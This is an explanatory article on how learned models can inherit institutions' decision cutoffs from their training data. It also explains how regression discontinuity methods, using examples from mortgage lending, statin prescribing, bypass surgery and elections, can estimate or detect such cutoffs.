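# Finding Human Decision Rules in Learned Models with Discontinuity Methods

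## How a model can learn an institution's cutoff from data

Institutions decide many cases by comparing a number with a fixed value. For example, a lender might reject applicants whose credit score is under 620, and a hospital might start a treatment once a blood value passes a certain level. A *decision rule* is a written or habitual policy that people in an institution use to decide cases. The number that the decision depends on is the rule's *running variable*, and the value at which the decision changes is its *cutoff*. A *quota* is a limit or target on how many cases receive a particular decision. If a clinic has a quota of 30 places a month, the number of places is fixed but the cutoff can move. The lowest priority score that gets a place may be 71 in March and 64 in April, depending on who applied.

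A *learned model* is a function that a computer fits to examples, whereas an ordinary program consists of steps that someone wrote down. Each example pairs a description of a case, such as an applicant's income, debts and credit score, with the answer the model should give for it, which is the *training label*. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, set out the standard procedure, known as supervised learning. Take a family F of candidate functions and a training set of n examples, with xᵢ for the description of case i and yᵢ for its label. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad each wrong answer is. Training looks for the function f in F with the smallest average loss:

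(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A model can learn a cutoff even though that formula contains no rule. With the common loss functions for yes-or-no labels, the best prediction for a set of similar cases is the share labeled yes. Suppose lenders deny 60 percent of applicants at a score of 619 and 30 percent at 620. A function that changes smoothly across those scores is wrong on both sides of the cutoff, so training favors one that drops abruptly at 620, provided that F contains such functions and the training set has enough cases nearby. Decision trees can easily produce this drop because they split cases at particular input values, but a straight line cannot. The outcome is an *inherited rule*, a decision rule that a model reproduces because its training data reflect the rule, not because a developer coded it.

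It is harder to go from the model back to the institution and tell whether an abrupt change in the model's output at some number is evidence that people once used that number as a cutoff. Social scientists use *regression discontinuity* to estimate a cutoff's effect by comparing cases just below it with cases just above it. An auditor can make the same comparison on a model's outputs. What the comparison proves about the people behind the data depends partly on how their rule could have entered the model.

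### Three routes into a model

A model can learn an institution's cutoff most directly when its training labels are the institution's own decisions. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) uses US mortgage applications from 2018, each labeled 1 if the lender approved it and 0 if the lender denied it. A model fitted to those labels is trained to predict what lenders did, including the effects of any cutoffs they used.

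The label may instead be an outcome that the decision changed. Suppose a hospital gives an effective treatment to every patient whose blood value is above 5. Patients at 5.1 then die less often than patients at 4.9, although they arrived slightly sicker, and a model that predicts death will assign them a lower risk. The treatment need not appear in the data. Real hospital models have learned patterns of this sort. In lending, *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) distinguishes models of approval from models of loan performance, and points out that performance is visible only for applicants who got a loan. If a lender strictly enforced a minimum score, there would be no repayment records below it, and a model could only guess there by extrapolating from applicants above it.

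The third way a model can learn a cutoff is from text. A language model's training text may include a lender's handbook that states the 620 minimum, news articles that discuss it, and forum posts by people whose banks turned them down at 612. Some of this text states the rule and some only applies it. How strong a trace the rule leaves in the model then depends on how much people write about it, which may have little to do with how many cases it has decided. The conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance is a well-documented rule of this kind.

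### Jumps, kinks and reversals

A rule's trace can be a *jump*, which is an abrupt change in a curve's level at one point. It can also be a *kink*, an abrupt change in slope without a change in level, or a *reversal*, a change in direction. In the invented figures below, each occurs at a score of 620.

| Credit score | Predicted denials, jump (%) | Predicted denials, kink (%) | Predicted denials, reversal (%) |
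|---|---|---|---|
| 590 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 600 | 62 | 62 | 54 |
| 610 | 60 | 60 | 44 |
| 620 | 30 | 58 | 34 |
| 630 | 28 | 48 | 40 |
| 640 | 26 | 38 | 46 |

In the jump column, predicted denials fall by 2 points at every step except the one into 620, where they fall by 30. In the kink column, they fall by 2 points a step up to 620 and by 10 points a step after that. In the reversal column, unlike the others, predicted denials rise as scores improve beyond 620.

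Scores ten points apart are not quite enough to establish the jump, though, because a curve that fell steeply but smoothly from 60 to 30 between 610 and 620 would produce the same column. Distinguishing the two requires more closely spaced scores, which real records do not always contain.

### Cutoffs in US mortgage records

US mortgage lending illustrates the first route well because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders, which together handle the great majority of the country's mortgage business, to report each application and its outcome. Since 2018 the reports have included the applicant's credit score and debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of income that goes to debt payments. The public version omits the credit score, which only regulators and a few researchers can see.

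In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) plotted denial rates against credit scores for some 4.1 million applications for ordinary 30-year home purchase loans in 2018 and 2019. In every racial and ethnic group, denial was much less likely above a score of about 600, and it generally kept declining as scores rose. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev think this pattern is very likely driven by the requirements of the secondary market, where lenders sell their loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest government-sponsored purchasers of mortgages, required a score of at least 620 in those years, which only loosely matches the observed change. This is roughly what one would expect if the minimum bound many lenders but not all of them, since lenders can keep a loan or sell it elsewhere, but it means that nobody could infer the exact rule from the denial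 rates alone.

The cutoff is clearer in the debt-to-income ratio. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, analyzed more than 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024. Lenders denied a fairly steady 8 to 10 percent of applicants with ratios between 20 and 50 percent, and more than 80 percent of those with ratios above 60 percent. García and Garriga estimate that the denial rate jumps by 15 to 17 percentage points at a ratio of 50 percent, which they call the functional boundary for most lenders.

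They also tested 43 percent, a far better-known cutoff. Under federal rules, a ratio of at most 43 percent was long the main benchmark for a "qualified mortgage", a status that protects the lender from certain lawsuits. The jump there was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. So a less official cutoff may affect decisions far more than one written into regulations, and a model trained on these records would learn the less official one.

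Below a ratio of 20 percent, the denial rate was about 22 percent, higher than in the middle of the range, so applicants with very little debt appeared to do worse. García and Garriga attribute this to selection, since lenders who denied such applicants usually did so because of credit history or collateral. This explanation doesn't require a rule against low debt, so an analyst who assumed that every unusual bend in the curve reflected a policy would be mistaken here.

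The 50 percent estimate also has a limitation, because the public files group ratios above 50 percent into broad bands and García and Garriga replaced each band with its midpoint. In their 2024 data, 734,261 applications lie within five points below the cutoff and none within five points above it. Their estimate therefore compares applicants just under 50 percent with a band of applicants who may be well over it, and some of the 15 to 17 points may come from denials rising steeply within the band rather than jumping at the cutoff. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, using the fuller records, found denial much more likely above 50 percent, so the cutoff looks real even if the exact size of the jump is uncertain. They also found that applications bunch just below 50 percent, as though borrowers knew the limit and fitted their loans to it.

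A model can learn the cutoff from lending records. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* trains an additive model, which predicts by summing a separate curve for each input, on a 10 percent sample of the 2018 public records that remained after filtering. The model received no information about underwriting limits, yet in its curve for the debt-to-income ratio, the log-odds of approval (a rescaled probability) drop abruptly at around 50 percent. A decision tree trained on the same records splits applicants at 52 percent, a cutoff that probably no lender ever used. A model can misplace the cutoff in this way because the public files hold no exact values in a range just above 50 that includes 52, and a split anywhere in that range would sort the applicants equally well.

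Tenev planted a pattern in the lenders' decisions so that its presence would be certain. He took about 2 million loan applications from 2018 and switched randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials until that group's denial rate had doubled. He then trained a model on the altered decisions, giving it each applicant's credit score, debt ratio, income, state and county, and a few facts about the property, but not their ethnicity.

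The model predicted denial for 17.3 percent of Hispanic or Latino applicants. The rate was 19.3 percent in the altered data and 9.5 percent in the real decisions, so the model reproduced most of the planted bias. The other inputs, including location, were evidently close enough proxies for ethnicity. Tenev adds that whether a model does this depends on the data and on how flexible the model is. The experiment concerns a bias against a group, not a cutoff, but it suggests that if a rule's running variable is missing from a model's inputs, the rule may slightly tilt the curves for many other inputs without causing a jump in any of them.

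### Thresholds with other origins

Many thresholds in models come from nature or other sources rather than from an institution's rules. A model of road accidents, for example, may show a sharp rise just below 0 °C because water freezes there.

Developers write other cutoffs in by hand. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes Earnest's "Knockout Rules", attributes that an applicant had to have to be eligible for a loan. Until June 2023 one of these rules, which was coded rather than learned, automatically declined anyone without at least a green card. The office also alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, in part or in whole, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, which the office regards as arbitrary. Until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could override the refinancing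 model at their discretion. If the allegation is right, the later model could have learned the underwriters' habits through its labels. Earnest denies the allegations, and the office did not identify a particular cutoff that the model had learned this way.

Users also apply thresholds to a model's score, and these are the thresholds that machine learning research usually studies with regression discontinuity. A firm might send an offer to every customer whose score is above 0.7, then compare customers just above and just below that score to estimate the offer's effect. Palomba and colleagues study systems that hand difficult cases to a human expert. Such a system scores each case by how likely the expert is to do better than the model, and sends the case to the expert if the score is at or above a set threshold. Comparing accuracy just below and just above the threshold shows how the expert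 changes accuracy for cases near it.

In that research, the running variable is the model's own output, and the analyst knows the cutoff because someone on the project set it, but doesn't know the effect of crossing it. With an inherited rule, the running variable is normally one of the model's inputs, the cutoff may be unknown, and the analyst wants to find out where the jump came from. The two are easy to confuse because one system can contain both. To turn his model's scores into approvals and denials, for instance, Tenev chose a threshold that denied about 7.2 percent of all applicants, the same share as in the altered data. The final decisions from such a system will change abruptly somewhere along almost any input that matters, even if the underlying score is perfectly smooth, so an analyst looking for an inherited rule needs the scores.

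### Why silent inheritance matters

A coded rule is written in a program or a policy manual, so a company can delete it. Earnest agreed to delete its immigration rule, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Because an inherited rule isn't written down, a lender may not know that it is applying an unlawful one, and the applicant may never find out either. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial. The Massachusetts office alleges that when one of Earnest's models failed to generate a reason, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application, with no insight into the model.

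A learned cutoff can also go out of date. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the minimum credit score of 620 for new loan files in its automated underwriting system from November 16, 2025. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, as National Mortgage Professional reported in *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025). A model that learned a step at 620 from decisions made from 2018 to 2024 would keep it until someone retrained or corrected the model.

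It is unclear how many borrowers that would hurt. In its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, Fannie Mae says it expects the change to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals, since its own risk assessment never relied on the score. The minimum score only determined who was eligible for that assessment. The system had therefore not assessed the risk of the applicants the minimum shut out, and a model trained on the resulting denials would keep treating them as bad prospects on no better evidence than the old rule.

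The model in the hospital example correctly predicts a low risk of death for patients above the cutoff. Their risk is low because the hospital treats them. If doctors used this prediction to decide who could safely go without treatment, they would withdraw treatment from the patients it was keeping alive.

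## Regression discontinuity at a known cutoff

In the hospital example, comparing everyone who got the treatment with everyone who didn't would not show the treatment's effect, because the treated patients were already sicker. Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell faced a similar problem in 1960, when they studied whether a National Merit award helped American students win other scholarships and changed their career plans. Award winners had better test scores than other students and would probably have done better anyway. But the award depended on whether a score exceeded a threshold, and students just above a threshold are much like students just below it. The difference in later outcomes between those two groups could therefore show the effect of the award.

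Their study was the first to use regression discontinuity. According to Lee and Lemieux, economists took little notice of the design until the late 1990s. It is now common in economics, political science, education, epidemiology and criminology.

### Sharp and fuzzy designs

Let X be the running variable, c the cutoff and Y the outcome. Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and nobody ever observes both. In a *sharp* design, every case at or above c gets the treatment and no case below c does. Hahn, Todd and Van der Klaauw (1999), in *Evaluating the Effect of an Antidiscrimination Law using a Regression-Discontinuity Design*, worked out what such data can reveal, and their results reached a wide audience through *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression-Discontinuity Design* (2001). The average effect of the treatment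 at the cutoff, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c], equals the difference between two limits:

τ(sharp) = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

Here E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among cases whose running variable equals x. The downward arrow means x approaches c from above, and the upward arrow means x approaches c from below.

The equation holds if average potential outcomes are continuous at the cutoff:

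lim(x→c) E[Y(0) | X = x] = E[Y(0) | X = c], and likewise for Y(1)

In words, the average outcome would have passed through c without a jump if nobody had received the treatment, and also if everybody had. The averages may still rise or fall steeply near c. No one can test this assumption directly, because there are no untreated cases above the cutoff. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) gives an example of how it can fail. Suppose a school awards scholarships by exam grade, and some parents successfully appeal when their child narrowly misses. If these parents also help their children in later exams, the students just above the line would have done better than those just below it even without the scholarship.

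In a *fuzzy* design, crossing the cutoff changes only the probability of treatment. Let D be 1 for a treated case and 0 otherwise. The effect is then a ratio of two jumps:

τ(fuzzy) = (jump in E[Y | X] at c) ÷ (jump in P(D = 1 | X) at c)

If crossing a cutoff raises the share of patients on a drug by 20 percentage points and lowers average blood pressure by 2 units, the ratio is −10 units per treated patient. A sharp design is the special case where the denominator is 1.

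A treatment helps some people more than others, and Hahn and colleagues show that the −10 is the average effect among people whose treatment changes at the cutoff. It excludes people who would take the drug, or refuse it, on either side. This interpretation requires that crossing the cutoff never lead anyone to refuse a treatment they would otherwise take, and that near the cutoff a person's score be unrelated to how they would respond. Continuity also requires that crossing the cutoff affect the outcome only through this treatment.

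A jump can be fuzzy even when people apply a rule exactly. Hahn and colleagues describe a college that awards fellowships by test score but uses different cutoffs for different ethnic groups. The awards may look partly random to an analyst who doesn't know about the separate cutoffs.

### Estimating the size of a jump

Few cases, if any, lie exactly at the cutoff, so an analyst must estimate both limits from nearby cases. Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate the procedure with data that Erik Meyersson collected on 2,629 Turkish municipalities. The running variable is the margin by which an Islamic party won or lost the 1994 mayoral election, and the cutoff is zero. The outcome is the percentage of women aged 15 to 20 who had completed high school by 2000. On average, this percentage was lower where an Islamic party had won, but those municipalities may already have been more religiously conservative.

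The analyst first chooses a *bandwidth*, h, and discards every case farther than h from the cutoff. The analyst usually weights the remaining cases by distance, from 1 at the cutoff to 0 at the edge of the band, then fits one straight line to the cases below the cutoff and another to the cases above it. The estimated effect is the height of the upper cases' line at the cutoff minus the height of the lower cases' line there. In the Turkish data, the lines reach 12.65 percent from below and 15.66 percent from above. A narrow Islamic victory appears to have raised women's high school completion by 3.02 percentage points, the opposite of what the overall averages suggest.

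The bandwidth can greatly affect the estimate. A wide band includes more cases, which reduces random error, but a straight line may fit a curved relationship badly over that range and miss its height at the cutoff. Standard software picks the bandwidth that minimizes the expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. With straight lines, the bias grows roughly with h² and the variance shrinks with 1/(nh), where h is the bandwidth and n is the number of cases. The best bandwidth is then proportional to n^(−1/5), so it halves when the sample is 32 times as large. For the Turkish elections, the selected bandwidth was 17.2 percentage points, which kept 795 municipalities. Turning off one technical setting doubled the bandwidth to 35.0 but moved the estimate only to 2.84.

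A bandwidth chosen this way is good for the estimate but causes trouble for the confidence interval. It deliberately accepts some bias in exchange for less noise, whereas the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that there is no bias. Such intervals contain the true effect less often than the advertised 95 percent of the time. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) explains the remedy that Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik proposed in 2014. They estimate the bias from the curvature of the data near the cutoff and subtract it. Because that estimate is itself uncertain, they also enlarge the standard error:

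robust interval = (estimate − estimated bias) ± 1.96 × (enlarged standard error)

For the Turkish data, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 5.82 points and the robust one from −0.31 to 6.28. Only the usual interval excludes zero, so the choice of interval determines whether the estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Nearly all of the difference comes from the robust interval's larger standard error, since the estimated bias is only about 0.04 points.

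*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes an easy way to get a robust interval by keeping the straight lines for the estimate and using curves one order higher, here quadratics, for the interval. This works in the Turkish data, where a bandwidth of 20 for every step gives a robust interval of −1.12 to 6.41 for the straight-line estimate, identical to the usual interval from a quadratic fit. Robust intervals remain a standard point of comparison, and *PLRD* (2025) includes them among its baselines for a newer method.

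Many earlier researchers instead fitted a polynomial of the third, fourth or fifth order to all the data on each side. A polynomial that follows the data well overall can still swing widely at the ends of its range, and the cutoff is an end of the range for both curves. The estimate may also depend heavily on cases far from the cutoff. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Methodology for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2017) notes that estimates and intervals also change a lot with the order of the polynomial. *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021) reports that Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens reexamined several data sets with thousands to tens of thousands of cases and advised researchers to use local straight lines or quadratics. Someone looking for a human rule has even more reason to follow this advice, because a swing at the end of a polynomial can look like a jump where there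 was no rule.

### Statins at a risk score of 20

British doctors use a score called QRISK to estimate a patient's percentage chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event in the next ten years. From 2008 to 2014, national guidance recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for patients who scored 20 or more. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* (Scott, Redaniel and colleagues, 2022) studied 31,649 patients with scores from 10 up to 30 who had never taken statins. The design is fuzzy because doctors weigh many things besides the score.

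| Patients | Prescribed statins at score 19 (%) | Prescribed statins at score 20 (%) | Estimated jump (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 9.7 | 18.1 | 9.0 | 7.8 to 10.3 |
| Practices that followed the guideline | 13.3 | 32.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 to 20.5 |

The estimated jumps come from a fitted model, so they differ slightly from the gaps between neighboring percentages. The second row covers 11,758 patients in what Scott and colleagues call adhering practices, where prescribing rose by more than average at the cutoff. Even in these practices, two-thirds of patients with a score of 20 got no statin within 60 days.

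For these practices a rough version of the fuzzy ratio needs only group averages. Later total cholesterol averaged 5.1 mmol/L among patients who scored 20 or more and 5.6 among those who scored less. The shares with a statin prescription were 35.0 and 6.0 percent:

(5.1 − 5.6) ÷ (0.350 − 0.060) = −0.5 ÷ 0.29 ≈ −1.7 mmol/L

Because the two cholesterol averages are rounded, the answer could be anywhere from about −1.4 to −2.1. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats a patient who scored 11 as comparable to one who scored 29. Hahn and colleagues show that a ratio of plain averages is a legitimate fuzzy estimator if the band is narrow, but they recommend fitting local lines instead because averages perform poorly at the edge of the data.

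Scott and colleagues fitted lines on each side of the cutoff and adjusted for age and sex. They estimate that a statin prescription lowered cholesterol by 1.33 mmol/L (interval 0.73 to 1.93), which they consider similar to the results of randomized trials. They don't report the ratio's numerator, which is the drop in average cholesterol at the cutoff, but multiplying 1.33 by the 18-percentage-point jump in prescribing gives about 0.24 mmol/L. This figure is approximate because just 34 percent of the patients had a later cholesterol reading, and the jump in prescribing may have been different among them.

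The missing readings may also bias the estimates. About 44 percent of patients above the cutoff had a follow-up reading, compared with 30 percent below. If crossing 20 prompted doctors to order a follow-up test, the measured patients on the two sides may not be comparable. As a check, Scott and colleagues filled in the missing values statistically. With other bandwidths and curved fits, their estimates ranged from a reduction of 0.77, with an interval that included zero, to a reduction of 1.62.

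The study's main purpose was to look for side effects, but the fuzzy design's estimates were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Dividing by a jump of 0.18 multiplies any random error in the outcome by more than five. For type 2 diabetes, the study estimated an increase of 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −4.0 to 10.4. One review of randomized trials had found an increase of about 0.4 points, which this study could not have distinguished from zero.

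### Checking the comparison

Nobody can test continuity directly, but an analyst can check some of its consequences. One is that roughly as many cases should fall just above the cutoff as just below it, unless people can manipulate scores. In the Turkish elections, the Islamic party lost 47 municipalities and won 53 by margins of up to two points, about what coin flips would produce. A *density test* estimates the density of cases on each side of the cutoff and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.16 for the elections and 0.47 for the QRISK scores, so neither result is clear evidence of manipulation. The test can miss manipulation if equal numbers of people move in both directions.

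Another check is *covariate balance*. Traits fixed before the treatment, such as a town's earlier population, shouldn't jump at the cutoff. Cattaneo and colleagues tested nine such traits with the same procedure they used for the outcome and found no jump larger than chance could explain. Scott and colleagues saw no abrupt change in their patients' age, sex, earlier cholesterol or medical reasons to avoid statins. They also tested an outcome that statins should not affect, hospital admission for injury or poisoning, and estimated a jump of 0.19 percentage points with an interval from −1.47 to 1.86.

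Analysts can also repeat the estimate at *placebo cutoffs*, values where no rule applies. Cattaneo and colleagues tested margins of one, two and three points on either side of zero, using only municipalities on the same side of the real cutoff to exclude its effect. All six p-values were above 0.4, but this is weak reassurance because the samples were so small. For example, the estimate at a margin of one point used only 79 municipalities and had an interval from −10.0 to 13.1, so analysts could easily have missed a real jump of 3 points.

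Placebo tests have a further weakness in fuzzy designs, where the estimated effect is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in treatment. Scott and colleagues estimated the effect on cholesterol at scores of 10 and 30 and got +7.19 and −11.65 mmol/L. Both intervals included zero, which they interpreted as no evidence of an effect. But 7.19 mmol/L is more than most people's total cholesterol. If prescribing barely changes at a score, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take nearly any value. A more informative test would look separately for a jump in prescribing and a jump in cholesterol at those scores.

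All of these methods work best when the running variable can take many values close to the cutoff. Many institutional numbers can't, such as age in whole years or debt ratios that public mortgage files group into bands. If patients have whole-number scores from 15 to 24 and the cutoff falls between 19 and 20, even a million patients provide only ten points through which to draw two lines, and the size of the jump depends on the assumption that each line continues straight across the gap. Some analysts instead treat cases at the nearest values on each side as if they had been randomly assigned to treatment or no treatment, which avoids extrapolation but assumes that patients at 19 and 20 are alike apart from the treatment.

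### Heaping and the birth-weight dispute

*Heaping* is an excess of recorded values at round numbers, caused by rounding or by the measuring instrument. It caused the most serious problems in a well-known study of newborns. Doctors classify babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and these babies tend to receive more intensive care. *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle, Kowalski and Williams, 2010) compared American babies on either side of that weight. Those just below it were less likely to die in their first year, although lighter babies normally face a higher risk. The paper concluded that the extra care was saving lives.

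Barreca, Guldi, Lindo and Waddell (2011) objected in *Saving Babies?* that recorded birth weights cluster at certain values, including 1,500 grams, and that babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams had unusually high mortality. Those babies count as just above the cutoff, so they made the comparison group look worse and the extra care look more effective. When Barreca and colleagues left out the babies closest to the cutoff, the estimated benefit shrank considerably.

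This can happen even if the extra care does nothing. Suppose that at hospitals with precise scales, 5 percent of babies near 1,500 grams die on both sides of the cutoff. Suppose also that other hospitals round weights to the nearest 100 grams and serve poorer families, and that 9 percent of their babies die.

| Recorded weight (grams) | Babies from precise scales | Babies rounded to 1,500 | Deaths | Mortality (%) |
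|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,470 to 1,499 | 300 | 0 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 1,500 to 1,529 | 300 | 200 | 33 | 6.6 |

Mortality appears to jump by 1.6 points at the cutoff only because the rounded babies all fall on one side. Removing everyone recorded at exactly 1,500 would make the jump disappear. Analysts call this a *donut hole* estimate. However, the cases nearest the cutoff are the most informative, and without them the lines have to extrapolate farther. In the Turkish data, which show no sign of heaping, leaving out elections decided by less than 0.3 points raised the estimate from 3.02 to 3.41.

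Almond and colleagues replied that excluding the babies near 1,500 grams made the estimated benefit smaller but still large, and hardly changed it at hospitals with lower-quality care. The dispute showed that the size of the estimated benefit depended heavily on a small group of babies whose recorded weights were partly a product of rounding, but it did not show that the extra care was useless. Round numbers are a particular hazard because institutions often put their cutoffs there, where heaping is worst.

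### Bypass surgery after the 80th birthday

The cutoffs so far were all official. Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues looked for one that no guideline mentioned in *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (2020). They suspected that doctors think of a patient who has just turned 80 as being "in their 80s" and therefore frailer than someone two weeks short of 80. Psychologists call this left-digit bias, and shops exploit it when they charge $4.99 instead of $5.00.

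Olenski and colleagues examined Medicare patients who entered hospital with a heart attack between 2006 and 2012. Surgeons performed bypass operations on 7.0 percent of patients admitted in the two weeks before their 80th birthday (308 of 4,426) and on 5.3 percent of those admitted in the two weeks after it (265 of 5,036), a difference of 1.7 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 2.7). The researchers found no corresponding difference around the 77th, 78th, 79th, 81st, 82nd or 83rd birthdays, which served as placebo cutoffs. This comparison is simpler than fitting a line on each side of the cutoff, but people age so little in four weeks that a gradual decline in surgery with age could hardly account for the gap.

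The later group has 610 more patients than the earlier one, an imbalance far too large for chance. If the later window included the birthday itself, and so had 15 days instead of 14, that would account for about half of the excess. The two groups had similar baseline characteristics, and patients can't choose when they turn 80. But if the 610 extra patients were all people whom no surgeon would have operated on at any age, the later rate without them would be 6.0 percent. That is still below the earlier group's 7.0 percent, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. The evidence for a habit among doctors is good, though not as strong as the published interval suggests.

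### Estimating an effect and showing a rule

A jump at a cutoff can serve two purposes. Dividing the jump in outcomes by the jump in treatment estimates the treatment's effect. A jump in decisions alone can show that the people making them treat cases differently on either side of the cutoff. The second purpose doesn't require outcome data or an effective treatment, so the jump in statin prescribing at 20 would be equally good evidence of a rule if statins had no effect.

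In the bypass study, Olenski and colleagues also found that 30-day mortality was 2.1 percentage points higher among patients admitted after their 80th birthday, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.7. If the 1.7-point drop in bypass surgery were the only cause, the fuzzy ratio would be 2.1 ÷ 1.7, or about 1.2 extra deaths for every operation not performed, which is impossible because each patient who goes without surgery can account for at most one death. Some of the mortality difference must be chance, or the patients must have differed in other ways, or doctors must also have become more cautious with other treatments at 80. Caution with other treatments would invalidate an estimate of what bypass surgery does, but it would make it more likely that doctors habitually treat 80-year-olds differently.

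Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that mortgage applications bunch just below a debt ratio of 50 percent. Such manipulation could bias an estimate of the limit's effects, since borrowers on the two sides may differ, but it is also a sign of the rule.

Showing that decisions follow a rule still requires some of the same checks. A jump in decisions could come from heaping, if cases recorded at a round number differ from their neighbors, or from an abrupt change in who applies. An auditor who can set a model's inputs directly avoids some of these problems. With historical records, the analyst must also avoid selecting data based on the result. Scott and colleagues picked their adhering practices because prescribing rose there. That is reasonable for estimating the effects of statins, but the resulting 18-point jump overstates how closely British doctors in general followed the guideline. The 9-point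 jump among all patients is better evidence of that.

A model trained on these patients' prescriptions would have that 9-point jump to learn from. A model trained on their later cholesterol would have a much smaller one. If each prescription lowered cholesterol by 1.33 mmol/L, average cholesterol among all patients would drop by only about 0.12 mmol/L at a score of 20, while individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 1.1 mmol/L. A rule that is obvious in a model of doctors' decisions could therefore be almost undetectable in a model of their patients' health.

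## Searching for unknown cutoffs and quotas

The researchers who studied bypass surgery suspected a cutoff at the 80th birthday before they tested for it. An auditor looking for an unwritten or secret rule usually has no suspected cutoff to start from. Porter and Yu (2015), in *Regression discontinuity designs with unknown discontinuity points*, mention colleges that hide the score they require for a scholarship offer so that applicants can't aim for it and rival colleges can't respond to it.

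A published cutoff can also be the wrong one to test. Nearly all public universities in Texas post test scores that guarantee admission, but *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (Mountjoy, 2025) found that the chance of admission often jumps at scores well below the posted ones. Estimating a jump at every possible value and picking the largest will nearly always produce an apparent cutoff, even when none exists.

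### Why a scan finds false jumps

Suppose an auditor tests 100 values for a jump at the 5 percent significance level, and none of them has a rule. If the tests are independent, about five will look significant, and the chance of at least one false jump is 99.4 percent. The largest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 2.7 standard errors from zero. Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple testing*. To keep the chance of any false jump at 5 percent, the auditor would have to set the threshold at about 3.5 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

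In a real scan, neighboring tests share most of their data, so a threshold of 3.5 is stricter than necessary. The right threshold depends on the spacing of the values, the bandwidth and the noise. Porter and Yu discuss formulas for the largest of many jump estimates, but these assume evenly spaced data and equal noise everywhere. In one set of simulations, a test based on such a formula produced false alarms much more often than its stated rate. Researchers therefore often find the threshold by simulation or require much stronger evidence than usual.

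Altmejd, Barrios-Fernández and colleagues (2020), in *O Brother, Where Start Thou?*, searched for hidden minimum SAT scores at 526 US colleges. For each college and year, they estimated the jump in enrollment at every score between the 5th and 50th percentiles of applicants. If each college had about 20 such scores, that would be more than 10,000 tests a year, and testing at the 5 percent level would produce about 500 false jumps. They used a stricter standard, accepting a jump only if it exceeded five percentage points and had a p-value below 0.0001, which would leave about one false jump a year. They also required the jump to appear at the same score in at least five years.

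Only 21 colleges remained after the researchers also dropped a few whose minimums were public. The search used applicants without siblings, while the main study was about siblings, so a chance pattern that suggested a cutoff could not also inflate the study's results. These precautions make the 21 cutoffs credible, but the search would have missed colleges whose minimums were weak or changed every year or two.

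### LoRD3

*Automated Local Regression Discontinuity Design Discovery* (Herlands, McFowland and colleagues, 2018) presents LoRD3, a method that automates the whole search, including the choice of running variable. LoRD3 takes a table of cases with a column for the treatment or decision.

The search starts by fitting a smooth background curve, f(x), to the decisions, usually a low-order polynomial in the inputs. The curve must be flexible enough to follow gradual trends, since a steep slope could otherwise be mistaken for a jump, but too stiff to follow a jump itself. Herlands and colleagues rule out deep neural networks for this because they can fit abrupt steps. Near an upward jump, a smooth curve is too high just before the cutoff and too low just after it. The residuals (the actual decisions minus the curve) are therefore mostly negative just before the cutoff and mostly positive just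 after it.

LoRD3 looks for this pattern around every case in turn. It takes the case and its nearest neighbors, k cases in all, and divides them into two groups with a straight boundary through the center, trying k − 1 directions. With a single running variable, the boundary simply separates lower values from higher ones. For each division, LoRD3 compares a null model, in which all the residuals share one mean, with an alternative in which each group has its own. The *log likelihood ratio* measures how much better the alternative fits. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ throughout the neighborhood, the ratio simplifies to:

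LLR = [n₀n₁ ÷ (n₀ + n₁)] × (r₁ − r₀)² ÷ (2σ²)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups, and r₀ and r₁ are their mean residuals. Suppose a neighborhood has 50 cases on each side, mean residuals of −0.1 and 0.1, and σ = 0.4. The ratio is 25 × 0.04 ÷ 0.32, or about 3.1, which corresponds to a difference of 2.5 standard errors. That would be significant in a single test, but in 100 independent tests there is about a 70 percent probability that chance would produce at least one difference this large. For yes-or-no decisions, Herlands and colleagues derive a version that compares odds instead of means, and in their simulations it located the jumps better.

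A randomization test then sets the significance threshold. LoRD3 generates many artificial data sets in which the decisions follow the background curve plus random noise, with no jump. It repeats the scan on each one and records the highest ratio. A neighborhood in the real data is significant at the 5 percent level if its ratio exceeds 95 percent of those maximums. Because each artificial scan covers the same cases as the real one, the threshold accounts for both the number of tests and their overlap.

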